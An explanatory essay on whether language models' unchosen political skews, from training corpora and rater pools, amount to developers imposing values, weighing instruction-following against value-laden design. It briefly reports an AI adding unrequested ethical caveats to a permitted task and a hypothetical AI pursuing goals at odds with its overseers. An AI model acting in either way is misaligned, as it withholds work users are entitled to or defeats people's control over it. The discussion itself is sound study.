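# Unchosen values in instruction-following language models, and whether developers impose them

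## How a language model comes to have opinions nobody chose

Large language models power chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn to write from very large collections of text, and then from examples and judgments of what a good answer looks like. On questions that divide people, such as abortion, taxation or immigration, their answers can be closer to the views of some groups than of others, often without anyone at the company that built the model having chosen this. People disagree about whether the company has still imposed those views on its users, and whether it can escape that charge by training the model to do what users ask, with no moral outlook of its own.

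*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) separates questions that call for a value judgment from questions that call for a fact, using an example about closing the gates and stopping immigration. A statistics office publishes the answer to "What is the current immigration rate?" The answer to a question like "Should immigration be reduced?" depends on how much weight a person gives to wages, housing, national identity or the claims of refugees, so two people who agree on every figure can still answer it differently.

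Someone who types only that question has not told the model which position to take. The model could argue for a reduction, argue against one or set out both sides and still follow the instruction. Its default answer is the one it gives when the user's instruction leaves this open. Models choose words partly at random, so the default answer can vary each time the question is asked, and a single reply reveals little. Bhatia and colleagues therefore have a model answer each question five times, use a second model to estimate how likely each answer is to express support, neutrality or opposition, and average the results over many questions on the same topic. They call the resulting set of three probabilities the model's value on immigration.

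A skew is a systematic tendency in a model's default answers towards the views of one group. The word does not imply that the tendency is wrong. The developer is the company or institute that made the model. An unchosen value is a skew that nobody at the developer decided the model should have.

### The corpus and the base model

Developers begin with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Outsiders can seldom inspect the corpus. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the exact mixture of data, the filters and the list of rejected sources are missing even for many models that anyone can download. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. It is convenient to follow because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, the code and the intermediate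 versions of the model from every stage with their paper, *Olmo 3*.

Ettinger and colleagues started from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text (a token is a word or a piece of one), including web pages, academic papers and computer code, and trained on a mixture of about 6 trillion. Building such a mixture takes many decisions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), curators typically start by giving extra weight to sources they consider high quality, such as Wikipedia and books. They also remove duplicates and select text that meets safety and ethical constraints. To guide such choices, Ettinger and colleagues trained small models and compared their scores on benchmarks they had chosen to prioritize science, medicine, mathematics and code.

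None of those benchmarks measures which side of a dispute over immigration the text favours. A team that picks the mixture with the best scores therefore also picks a balance of opinion, without having looked at it. Removing duplicates can shift that balance without anyone intending it, since a pamphlet that campaigners have copied onto five hundred sites may afterwards count once. Favouring encyclopedias and academic papers over discussion forums can shift it too, if the people who write them differ politically from the people who post on forums. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) noted in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that researchers widely traced models' behaviour to their training data, yet no study had quantified how much of that data was political.

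Suppose that six in ten of the passages in a corpus that take a side on immigration oppose reducing it. (The figure is invented, and any uneven split would illustrate the point.) Pretraining on that corpus produces a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. It continues text roughly the way similar text usually continues. Given the first half of a newspaper column that calls for lower immigration quotas, it will probably write a second half that does the same. Given an opening that favors neither side, it will more often than not produce text that opposes a reduction, because more of the text it learned from did.

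A base model has no single opinion on immigration. It can produce any opinion that was common enough in the corpus, though it produces some more readily than others. It is also poor at conversation and may follow a question with more questions, as if writing a survey form. Bhatia and colleagues had to add the word "Response:" after each question to get their base models to answer.

### From base model to assistant

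Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Its details change from year to year, but *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) still describes developers as adding supervised learning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning to a pretrained model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects example instructions paired with good answers, and adjusts the model to make those answers more likely. Bhatia and colleagues describe two popular open collections, Alpaca, a set of task-like prompts and answers generated by a language model, and WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Developers use both mainly to make models better at following instructions in general, not to teach particular ethical values. But some of the examples touch on disputed topics, and a developer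 who adopts a collection for its size and variety also adopts its answers on those topics. WildChat's answers come from an older model, so any leanings GPT-3.5 had can pass to a new model whose developer has never examined them.

Preference optimization makes answers judged better more likely than answers judged worse. In the standard version, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. A reward model then learns from the rankings to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. (Some methods, including the one that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3, learn from the comparisons directly and skip the reward model.)

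The rater pool consists of the people who write example answers or judge which answers are better. One of them might read two replies to the immigration question. The first sets out both sides in four tidy paragraphs and ends on the economic benefits of migration. The second argues for less immigration and repeats itself. The rater prefers the first, perhaps for its writing or its ending, but the data records only which reply the rater chose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a plain comparison of two answers may also hide how strong the preference was.

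The developer did choose which contractor to hire, where to hire, and what guidelines to give the raters. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model whose guidelines required annotators to rank three answers to each prompt by preference and by how well each followed the instructions. The dataset had 150,000 examples. Guidelines like these are quite specific about obedience but let the rater decide what "preference" means. Unless the developer asks, it will not know what its raters think about immigration, or whether a different rater pool would have ranked the answers differently.

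A reward model then extends the raters' verdicts to answers that no person has read. Some of the verdicts also come from language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined human checks with language-model judges guided by human preferences to produce 26 million pairs of answers, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that preference data from such judges may inherit their biases. In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without judges because a program can check whether a sum is right or the code runs. But no program can check whether immigration should be reduced, so any reward for an answer to that question has to come from somebody's preference or a model's imitation of it.

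When a user asks whether immigration should be reduced, the assistant might reply with a fair-sounding survey that puts the case against a reduction first and gives it more space. Nobody wrote that reply or approved its emphasis. The staff who picked the sources, example sets and contractors may have had good reasons that had nothing to do with immigration. But they have more than one chance to notice the emphasis, because developers of commercial models keep revising their preference data, test prompts and reward models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats this kind of training as a continuing process.

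### What an unchosen value is not

A wrong figure for last year's immigration is an error that the developer can correct using official statistics, and people on both sides of the debate should welcome the correction. There is no official figure against which to check a skew. Errors and skews can be hard to tell apart in practice, because arguments about immigration rely on factual claims about, for example, its effect on wages, and a model that reports the evidence accurately may look skewed to someone who believes otherwise.

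A skew also differs from a rule that the developer wrote down. OpenAI chose and published such rules in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave. On factual questions, the model should go by the evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context without taking a stance, but if asked whether slavery should be legal, it should state clearly that slavery is wrong. A sample answer on raising taxes on the wealthy gives arguments from each side, though users can ask for a one-sided answer instead. OpenAI conceded that its neutrality may be controversial, since the model may stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong. The company kept objectivity as the default when it revised the document in October 2026, as 林 (2026) reported from Taiwan in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則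 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*.

Writing such a rule does not fix every answer it covers. In the 2025 version, OpenAI asked the model to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidential support. But the acceptance of a view on immigration would differ among Americans, the world's population and the people who wrote the training text. Where the rule gives no guidance, the model can only draw on its training. OpenAI also acknowledged that its models did not yet fully behave as the document describes. An outsider who finds a lean in an answer about immigration often cannot tell whether it comes from the rule, a failure to follow the rule or the training text.

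A developer may discover a skew, consider it harmless or expensive to remove, and release the model anyway. Nobody decided that the model should have the skew, so it still counts as unchosen under this definition, but many people would call leaving it there a decision.

### The dispute

Critics argue that when a handful of companies build values into AI, they impose their own outlook on everyone who uses their products. Users must then live with values they did not choose.

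One response is to build an instruction-following model, which is trained to do what its user asks rather than pursue a moral outlook of its own. The difference between the two approaches is one of degree. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's model. Defenders of instruction-following say the values at work are the user's, because the model carries out the user's wishes. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI does keep some control. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses that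 build applications on its models direct those applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

Unchosen values put that reply in doubt. The person who asked whether immigration should be reduced expressed no wish about what the answer should be, so the model had nothing to obey on that point, yet its answer leaned one way. OpenAI accepts part of the difficulty. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, the company wrote that models need to understand human values to use good judgment where instructions do not address the situation. The revised document also warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. Both pieces of advice seem sensible, but neither gives the model a way to answer the immigration question without drawing on values the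 user did not supply.

The critics have a problem too, because "the developer's outlook" is a poor description of a lean that nobody at the developer chose and that much of its staff may dislike. If they still want to call it imposition, they need to explain how a developer can impose a lean without meaning to.

Who is right depends on the answers to several questions, most of them factual:

- Do models have skews at all, or do their answers change so much with the wording of a question that there is no opinion to impose?
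- How much of a skew comes from the corpus, and how much from the example answers and the rater pool? A developer has far more control over whom it hires than over what people have written on the internet.
- Does training a model to obey remove the leanings it inherited, or does it leave them in place for every case in which the user has given no direction?
- Can users override a skew by steering, that is, by instructing or adapting the model to answer as a named group or person would? If that works well for some groups and badly for others, "just ask for what you want" is a weaker defence than it sounds.
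- When companies corrected a skew on purpose, did they end up with fewer values of their own in the model, or only with different ones?
- Does imposing a value require intending it? Experiments cannot settle this one, and two people could agree on everything above it and still part ways here.

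## The case that instruction-following keeps developers' values out

If a model's job is to do what each user wants, its developer may not need to decide which moral or political views the model should hold. Many defenders of this approach came to it while thinking about how to keep very capable AI safe. Political skews were not their main concern, so their arguments have to be extended to cover skews, and parts of them apply only loosely.

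### A definition without a list of values

The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out the basic idea in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He calls an AI aligned with its operator, the person it works for, when it is trying to do what that person wants. The operator's wishes determine what the AI aims for, so the developer doesn't have to specify its values. A developer who wrote a list of approved values would have to settle what matters most in the immigration debate before the model could help anyone with it. Under Christiano's definition, the same assistant would help one operator draft a speech for lower quotas and another draft an appeal for a refugee charity. Christiano treats the question of which operator is right as a separate problem.

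Christiano's definition concerns what an assistant is trying to do, not how much it knows. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. A defender can describe some skewed answers in the same way. If an assistant puts the case against reducing immigration first because it has misjudged what the user would find useful, it is not pursuing a political aim of its own. An aligned assistant would also try to ask clarifying questions when the operator would want it to, weighing how much the operator seems to care about the matter against how annoying the question would be.

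In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called the property "intent alignment" and worried about failures much worse than a slanted answer. His stock example was a system that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. He conceded that the definition of intent alignment is very imprecise. Training a system towards an objective does not show that the system is trying to achieve it, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making it their goal. So a developer can train a model to obey and still not know whether it is trying to. Christiano thought "what H wants", where H is the operator, was even harder to pin down than "trying".

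Other writers have since argued for obedience more directly. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd argued that developers can avoid having to specify human values precisely and in a stable form if they aim for a system that does what people mean and checks with them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.) In a follow-up, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd was less confident that this would be easy but described instruction-following as the main target developers were pursuing. The computer scientist Boaz Barak went further in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). He wants AIs whose only goal is to obey the principles, regulations and instructions they receive, in intent as well as wording, and does not require them to have any inherent love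 for humanity.

### OpenAI's version and its fixed boundaries

OpenAI applied similar ideas to political bias after users of the newly launched ChatGPT complained about slanted answers. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), the company explained that its guidelines told the human reviewers who rate its models' answers not to favour any political group. It considered any bias that emerged anyway a bug. It also planned to let users define their AI's values "within broad bounds", which would mean allowing answers that OpenAI strongly disagreed with.

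By October 2026 this had grown into a Model Spec organized around five values. OpenAI calls one of them, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation. The other four are minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness does not mean taking instructions word for word. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI discusses a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

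OpenAI sets some rules that neither users nor businesses can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each policy and each instruction has an authority level, and that the higher one prevails in a conflict. OpenAI's safety boundary therefore overrides a request for help making a bomb, but a user who asks to be roasted can generally override a weaker default against abuse. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, and they cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the ranking of instructions. Users under 18 get further safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, the October revision left the red lines unchanged and kept the Model Spec as the only source of instructions at the highest level, though OpenAI now puts more emphasis there on privacy and legality and less on physical harm. The red lines also reflect values that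 OpenAI chose, since they begin from the principle that OpenAI regards human safety and human rights as paramount.

Four arguments for the view can be drawn from these texts. They rest on different assumptions, so if one fails, the others may still hold.

### Nobody wrote the skew

Imposing a value on people seems to require someone to impose it. When OpenAI tells its models to state clearly that slavery is wrong, a critic can ask who decided that and why. Nobody made such a decision about an unchosen political lean. If the lean appeared even though the reviewers' guidelines forbade favouring a political group, it appeared against the company's stated wishes.

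The argument is most convincing for leanings that come from the corpus. It is weaker where a developer hired the raters and wrote their guidelines. OpenAI partly acknowledged this in 2023 when it said it was working to share demographic information about its reviewers because they were another possible source of bias. The argument also assumes that nobody can impose a value without meaning to, which is disputed. Evidence that staff had measured a particular skew, liked it and kept it would defeat the argument in that case. Even without such evidence, the argument weakens once outsiders have published measurements of the skew, because the developer then knows what it is releasing.

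The argument has little to do with following instructions, since a base model or a model trained to follow a moral code could also have a skew that nobody chose. Nor do defenders of alignment necessarily think it is good for a skew to be unchosen. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), Christiano distinguished the technical work of alignment from companies' use of it to build extremely inoffensive chatbots. He feared that this use would turn people against the technical work as well. A comment defending his position adds that customers, developers and regulators should be able to choose an AI's properties, instead of leaving them to "technical contingencies of how AI is trained". An unchosen value is one of these contingencies, so although the developer may not be to blame for it, that is no reason to leave it in place.

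### Users can say otherwise

A default is only what OpenAI calls the model's "best guess", and users can override it, for example by asking for the strongest case for lower immigration. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an earlier OpenAI announcement, bases this on the principle of intellectual freedom, which holds that AI should help people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. On this view, a skew is like the default font in a word processor, which has to be set to something but which any user can change.

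Some defaults are harder to change. The model can adjust its tone or style from hints, but OpenAI wants it to depart from truthfulness or objectivity only on an explicit instruction, so that the change is visible to the user. Newsroom America reports that under the October 2026 version the model should not infer that a user wants a particular perspective from what it thinks the user would like to hear. This restriction makes sense because, as OpenAI warned in 2023, too much customization could produce flattering AIs that "mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". But it also means that everyone who does not ask for something else gets the default answer, including people who do not know that it is slanted.

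So the argument assumes that users notice a skew, know they can change it, and can describe what they want instead. It also assumes that the model follows their instructions about as well for one group as for another. Researchers have tested that last assumption by instructing models to answer as members of particular groups. If the answers were caricatures, or drifted back towards the default after a few exchanges, the argument would fail for those groups. It could also fail in practice if hardly anyone overrode the default, even if overriding worked perfectly.

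### A defect the developer can repair

In 2023, OpenAI called political biases "bugs, not features", which implies that they should be treated like other software defects. Software companies often release programs with defects. Customers complain and expect repairs, but they do not usually accuse the company of imposing the defects on them.

To fix a bug, a developer needs a description of correct behaviour and a way to test for departures from it. OpenAI's description is the Model Spec, and the company treats it as a serious bug when training teaches a model something inconsistent with that document. In March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the document's requirements as possible with a small number of examples. Newer models complied better than older ones. OpenAI considers most of the improvement genuine, though a small part comes from judging old models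 by recent rules. These results are evidence that a developer can train a model towards a written target, but they are much weaker evidence about skews. A small set of scenarios could easily miss a slight lean on immigration that appears only in the average of hundreds of answers.

The target is also disputed. Everyone agrees that a program should not crash, but people who disagree about immigration tend to disagree as well about what counts as favouring neither side. The company may also close a gap between the model's behaviour and the Model Spec by changing either one. Changing the Spec is sensible when the rule was badly written, but changing it to match a skew would mean that the company had chosen a value it did not originally choose.

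The argument would be much weaker if companies' attempts to remove a skew usually installed a different one, or if the same skew survived several generations of models despite serious attempts to remove it. Slow repair alone is not strong evidence against the argument. Constantin noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that OpenAI's models still fell short of the document in October 2026, but a company could say the same of almost any ambitious standard that it keeps revising.

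### Choosing the values would be worse

A developer that trained its model to do good would have to decide what is good on behalf of every user, which is the role OpenAI wants to avoid. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model opens with ethical questions that the user ought to consider first. Many people would approve of those questions, but the user did not ask for them, and a model that raised them anyway would be pressing one company's moral view on every such user.

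OpenAI moved a little further in this direction in October 2026, when it stopped giving "love humanity" its own section in the Model Spec. The company described this as one of several cuts to style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style, and would have ranked it higher.

Advocates of obedience acknowledge that it has drawbacks. Barak fears that governments will use highly obedient AIs against their citizens, because such AIs would not leak evidence of illegal spying, as a human employee might, or refuse an order to launch a nuclear weapon. Among other remedies, he suggests requiring AIs in government to put the constitution and other laws above the rest of their instructions. That may well be wise, but it means even a strong defender of obedience wants some limits that the person giving the orders cannot remove.

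The argument also assumes that if users do not supply the values, the developer must. OpenAI's 2023 post suggested another possibility: it wanted the public to make many of the decisions about defaults and hard limits collectively, and said that making them all alone would break its commitment to avoid an "undue concentration of power". Constantin reports that with the October 2026 revision, OpenAI again asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. Asking for comments still leaves the decision with OpenAI. But if a public process chose a model's values and most users accepted the result, the developer would not necessarily be imposing its own.

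### No developer values, or fewer of them

OpenAI's own documents rule out the strong claim a defender could make, that an instruction-following model contains no developer values at all. The company chose the hard rules, made objectivity a default and decided how to rank its own instructions against those of businesses and users. Christiano's definition does not help with the ranking, because it is about a single operator. Even the choice of obedience rests on a value, since OpenAI justifies it by saying it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. The company also grants that deciding what "helpful and safe" means is inherently value-laden. The point about authorship does not support the strong claim, because it shows at most that *unchosen* values are not the developer's.

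The modest claim, that an instruction-following model carries fewer of its developer's values than the alternatives do and that users can override them more easily, is much more plausible. OpenAI intended an earlier version of the Model Spec to cover every reason its models should refuse a request, so outsiders can at least read and debate the limits the company chose. Constantin describes most of the rules in the current version as defaults that users and developers can change. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a related argument about safety, that the goal of safely following instructions tolerates far more error in an AI's motivations than a plan to let the AI pursue long-term goals of its own. Political leanings may similarly do less harm in a model that sets them aside whenever a user gives clear directions.

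Finding a skew in an instruction-following model, even a large one, would not by itself refute the modest claim, because the claim only compares such models with models trained to act on a written set of values. A proper test would train two copies of the same base model, one in each way, and measure how far their default answers lean and how easily users can change them. There would be strong reason to doubt the claim if the instruction-following copy leaned just as far and was no easier for users to change.

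## The case that developers answer for values they did not choose

People hold companies responsible for many things that nobody at the company decided on. A bakery that sells contaminated bread has to recall it even if the baker did not know about the contamination. Critics of AI developers argue similarly that even if nobody chose a model's values, the developer is responsible for finding out about any skew in them, telling users and correcting it where possible.

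### Bias without intent

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave an early version of this reasoning in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, whatever its designers intended. They used real cases to identify three categories of bias, based on where the bias comes from.

Preexisting bias comes from attitudes and institutions older than the system. One example is a program for assessing loan applications that marks people down for living in a poor neighbourhood. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, or from forcing human judgments into a form that a computer can process. If a database of transplant patients spreads its matches over several screens, and doctors mostly pick from the first, the patients listed there gain an unintended advantage. Emergent bias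 appears only once the system is in use, because society has changed or the users differ from the people the designers had in mind.

Corpus skew is mostly preexisting bias. If most people who write about immigration online oppose reducing it, the text leaned that way before any developer collected it. Rater skew is also preexisting, though it comes from people the developer hired. Some training steps add technical bias, for example when the data records which reply a rater preferred but not why. An assistant tuned on the judgments of American raters may also show emergent bias once people in Kenya or Indonesia start using it.

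Friedman and Nissenbaum thought preexisting bias could enter a system despite the designers' best intentions, and they wanted freedom from bias to count as a measure of quality, alongside reliability and accuracy. So "nobody chose it" is a poor defence against their argument. A better defence is that a systematic lean is a bias in their sense only if it also treats someone "unfairly", so a critic has to say whom it harms. The loan program denies people money, whereas an assistant that puts the case against reducing immigration first does not deny anybody anything, at least not directly.

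### Whose writing reaches the model

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that web text over-represents dominant viewpoints, and that the imbalance grows at every stage, from who writes online to what ends up in the corpus.

The case starts with who writes the training text. OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2, an early model, by following links from the discussion site Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Harassment drives some people off the large sites. The places they go instead, such as small blogs by older people about age discrimination, have few incoming links, so the software that collects web pages is less likely to find them. Filtering then excludes more writing. The makers of one widely used corpus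 removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex. This removed pornography, but also pages that gay and transgender people wrote for each other.

According to Bender and colleagues, models trained on such text repeat its stereotypes to readers, some of whom belong to the groups concerned, and the output may end up in the next model's training data. They criticize developers for gathering more text than they can examine, a condition they call "documentation debt", but do not claim that developers wanted these results. They propose that developers collect only as much text as they can document. They also argue that a developer cannot stay out of politics by leaving the data alone, since any product that deals with contested norms will match some people's views and conflict with others'.

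The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg endorsed most of the Stochastic Parrots paper but thought it took an unacknowledged position on a political question. Goldberg (2021) argued in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* that a model can reflect either language as people use it or the world as somebody believes it should be, and that the first aim is at least as legitimate as the second. A historian comparing old newspapers needs a model that has learned their prejudices, and software for detecting abuse needs one trained on text containing slurs. Where such language is unwelcome, Goldberg would rather restrict the application than the model. Goldberg also described the paper's standard as "very much north-american and left-leaning".

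This is a strong defense of base models, though a commenter on Goldberg's post pointed out that text scraped from the web may be a poor sample of how people use language. It is a much weaker defense of assistants, because someone who asks whether immigration should be reduced wants an answer, not a sample of how people on the internet write about it.

### How nineteen models describe the same people

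While Bender and colleagues wrote about the text that goes into models, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) compared models' outputs in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. They had models describe people rather than answer political questionnaires, because a model's answers to those can change with the wording. From a database of notable figures, they picked 3,991 with political relevance, mostly politicians and soldiers but also activists, writers and judges, nearly all of them active in the past century. In November and December 2024, they asked 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East about these people, in as many of the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) as each model supported.

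The researchers first asked the model to describe each person, without hinting that they wanted its opinion. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked it to rate the attitude the text conveyed, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The score therefore depends on both how a model describes people and how it rates text, so two models could get different scores for identical descriptions. To measure attitudes towards ideologies, the researchers attached tags to each person, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the scores for each of 61 tags. They report only relative results, such as whether one group of models is more positive than another about environmentalists, and do not assume that a neutral score exists.

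The models' answers differed clearly depending on the language of the question. The models were more critical of the West when asked in Russian, friendlier to China when asked in Chinese, and friendlier to advocates of free markets when asked in Arabic. In English, French and Spanish, the models gave similar answers and favoured people associated with human rights, equality and the environment.

The developer's region mattered as well. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with minorities and civil liberties, and Chinese models were especially hard on critics of China. Two models made for Arabic speakers, Jais and Silma, were at the far conservative and nationalist end of the main dimension along which the models differed. Buyl and colleagues found the starkest contrast between Chinese companies' models questioned in Chinese and American companies' models questioned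 in English. Most of the people the American models rated more favourably were Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while most of those the Chinese models preferred were Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini was the most progressive of the American models, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said in an interview for Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that such effects may be small individually but substantial given how widely people will use these models.

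### Why a regional pattern does not show a choice

Buyl and colleagues say they did not aim to identify causes, and their evidence is weaker than the study's title, which suggests that developers put their outlook into their models. They list several ways a developer's location could affect a model: its training text, the languages it has to support, and local rules about what it may say. YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so Russian text probably makes up a larger share of its corpus than of Claude's. It could pick up Russian attitudes from that text even if everyone at Yandex disliked them.

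The differences between languages are hard to square with a literal reading of the title. A company has one staff and one set of owners, yet its model describes the same politician more warmly in one language than in another. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, likewise found that 13 openly available models gave substantially different moral judgments depending on the language. Differences inherited from the training text are a simpler explanation than deliberate choice, since it seems unlikely that so many companies decided to vary their models' morals by language. Governments may have influenced that text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that state-controlled media affect models through their training data.

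The best counter-evidence comes from Chinese models. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys of moral values that thousands of people in both countries had answered. All twenty models responded more like the Americans. On the World Values Survey, which asks how justifiable things like divorce and the death penalty are, the models' average similarity to Chinese respondents was about 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Being made in China narrowed that gap by only about 0.03. Beijing requires Chinese models to uphold "core socialist values", so it would be odd if their makers had chosen to make them respond like Americans. Haslett and colleagues think the available data and standard training methods are a more likely cause than a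 conscious decision.

This does not contradict Buyl and colleagues, because they compare models with each other, while this study compares models with populations. Chinese models can be tougher on Hong Kong dissidents than American models are and still be closer to Americans on divorce.

Some regional differences are probably choices, though not freely made ones. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others less than 3%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which is hard to explain by the training corpus or weaker technology. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish a cause, but the results are consistent with companies restricting answers to satisfy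 the government. Such a restriction would not be an unchosen value. A regional pattern could therefore reflect the company's preferences, the state's, or neither, and an observer cannot tell which from the pattern alone.

### The argument from selection and control

Critics can argue from developers' control over their models, without claiming that developers chose the models' values. The developer selects the corpus and the raters, can measure and change the resulting skew, profits from the model, and decides to release it. On this argument, anyone with that much control over a product must answer for its skew. Each premise has a reasonable reply.

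A developer that picks a source of training data does not pick every opinion in it. It also has limited room to choose. About half the text on the web is in English, by an estimate that Haslett and colleagues cite, so a developer that needs trillions of words will take in a lot of what English speakers think. It would be a stretch to call that a choice of values. This argument is weaker for raters, because the developer can ask about their opinions and recruit in more than one country.

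Buyl and colleagues, a university team with no special access to most of the models, questioned all 19 models in about a month, so cost is a poor excuse for a large company not to test its own. A better excuse is that nobody can test for everything. Bender and colleagues say that an audit requires knowing beforehand which social categories matter, and that these vary between cultures. Rozado (2025) also warned, in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, that political-orientation tests have calibration biases and that forced choices do not resemble ordinary use. Even a good comparison shows only that one model leans further than another, and De Bie doubts that neutrality can be defined at all. These difficulties limit what a developer can learn, but they hardly excuse it from testing its models or publishing the results.

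Defenders who call a skew a repairable defect grant that the developer can change it. Pan and Xu offer a hint of how much companies can do under pressure. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was the only one released before the government's rules took effect, though its academic origins may also explain the low rate. But teaching a model to refuse questions is much cruder than removing a slight lean from its answers. Deciding where to stop is harder still. If there is no agreed neutral point, every correction moves the model towards somebody's view and replaces an unchosen value with a chosen one. Critics can answer that leaving the skew alone also favours somebody. That seems right, but it means that every model leans, so critics cannot condemn a developer merely for releasing one that does.

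A company earns money from its assistant but not from the assistant's views on immigration, and a skew in those views may well drive customers away. The company saves money by not examining its data, which is the point of the complaint about documentation debt. But the argument depends little on profit, because the Allen Institute for AI gives Olmo 3 away and any skew in it would affect users in the same way.

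Developers release their models deliberately, which makes them answerable even for values they did not choose. The usual reply is that others share the responsibility. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020), which builds on Friedman's later work, describes a collective duty to remedy the social origins of bias as well as the bias in software. This is true, but developers still have their part of that duty. De Bie offers a more interesting reply by comparing AI with the press. Newspapers are not neutral either, and liberal democracies protect their freedom instead of enforcing neutrality. By analogy, regulators should prevent monopolies and let people choose among models with different leanings. But this only works where the models differ. A Chinese reader who wanted an assistant with typical Chinese views on divorce would not have found one among the twenty models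 that Haslett and colleagues tested.

The argument therefore gives developers good reason to test their models, report the results and take care over whom they hire. It gives much less support to removing every skew, because it doesn't establish what the answers should look like afterwards.

### The same argument from left and right

Critics on the left and the right both use this form of argument, about different skews. Bender and colleagues object that English-language web text over-represents white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views, and that developers who use it pass those views on. Critics on the right object that assistants are too progressive. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published Rozado's report, for instance, and Haslett and colleagues cite Rozado's earlier work as evidence that models align with liberal values. The right's complaint has also reached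 government. Humphreys (2025) recounts in *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias* that a 2025 executive order demands AI free from "top-down ideological bias".

A corpus might contain too much misogyny, and later training might still make the assistant's stated opinions more liberal than the public's. Haslett and colleagues suggest one way training could have this effect. Developers commonly train models to be harmless, but people disagree about what counts as harm, even if the goal sounds uncontroversial. The models in the Haslett study rated corporal punishment as less justifiable than Chinese respondents did. A developer could produce that result while believing it had only made its product safe.

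The argument from control applies whatever the content of the skew, so anyone who uses it against one lean has to accept it against the other. A progressive who holds developers answerable for stereotypes in the corpus must also hold them answerable for a liberal tilt that nobody planned, and a conservative who objects to the tilt cannot dismiss the stereotypes as just how people write. They can agree that a developer should measure and publish both skews, but they will disagree about which to correct, and for that they need to argue about stereotypes or corporal punishment directly.

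## Whose opinions the default answers resemble

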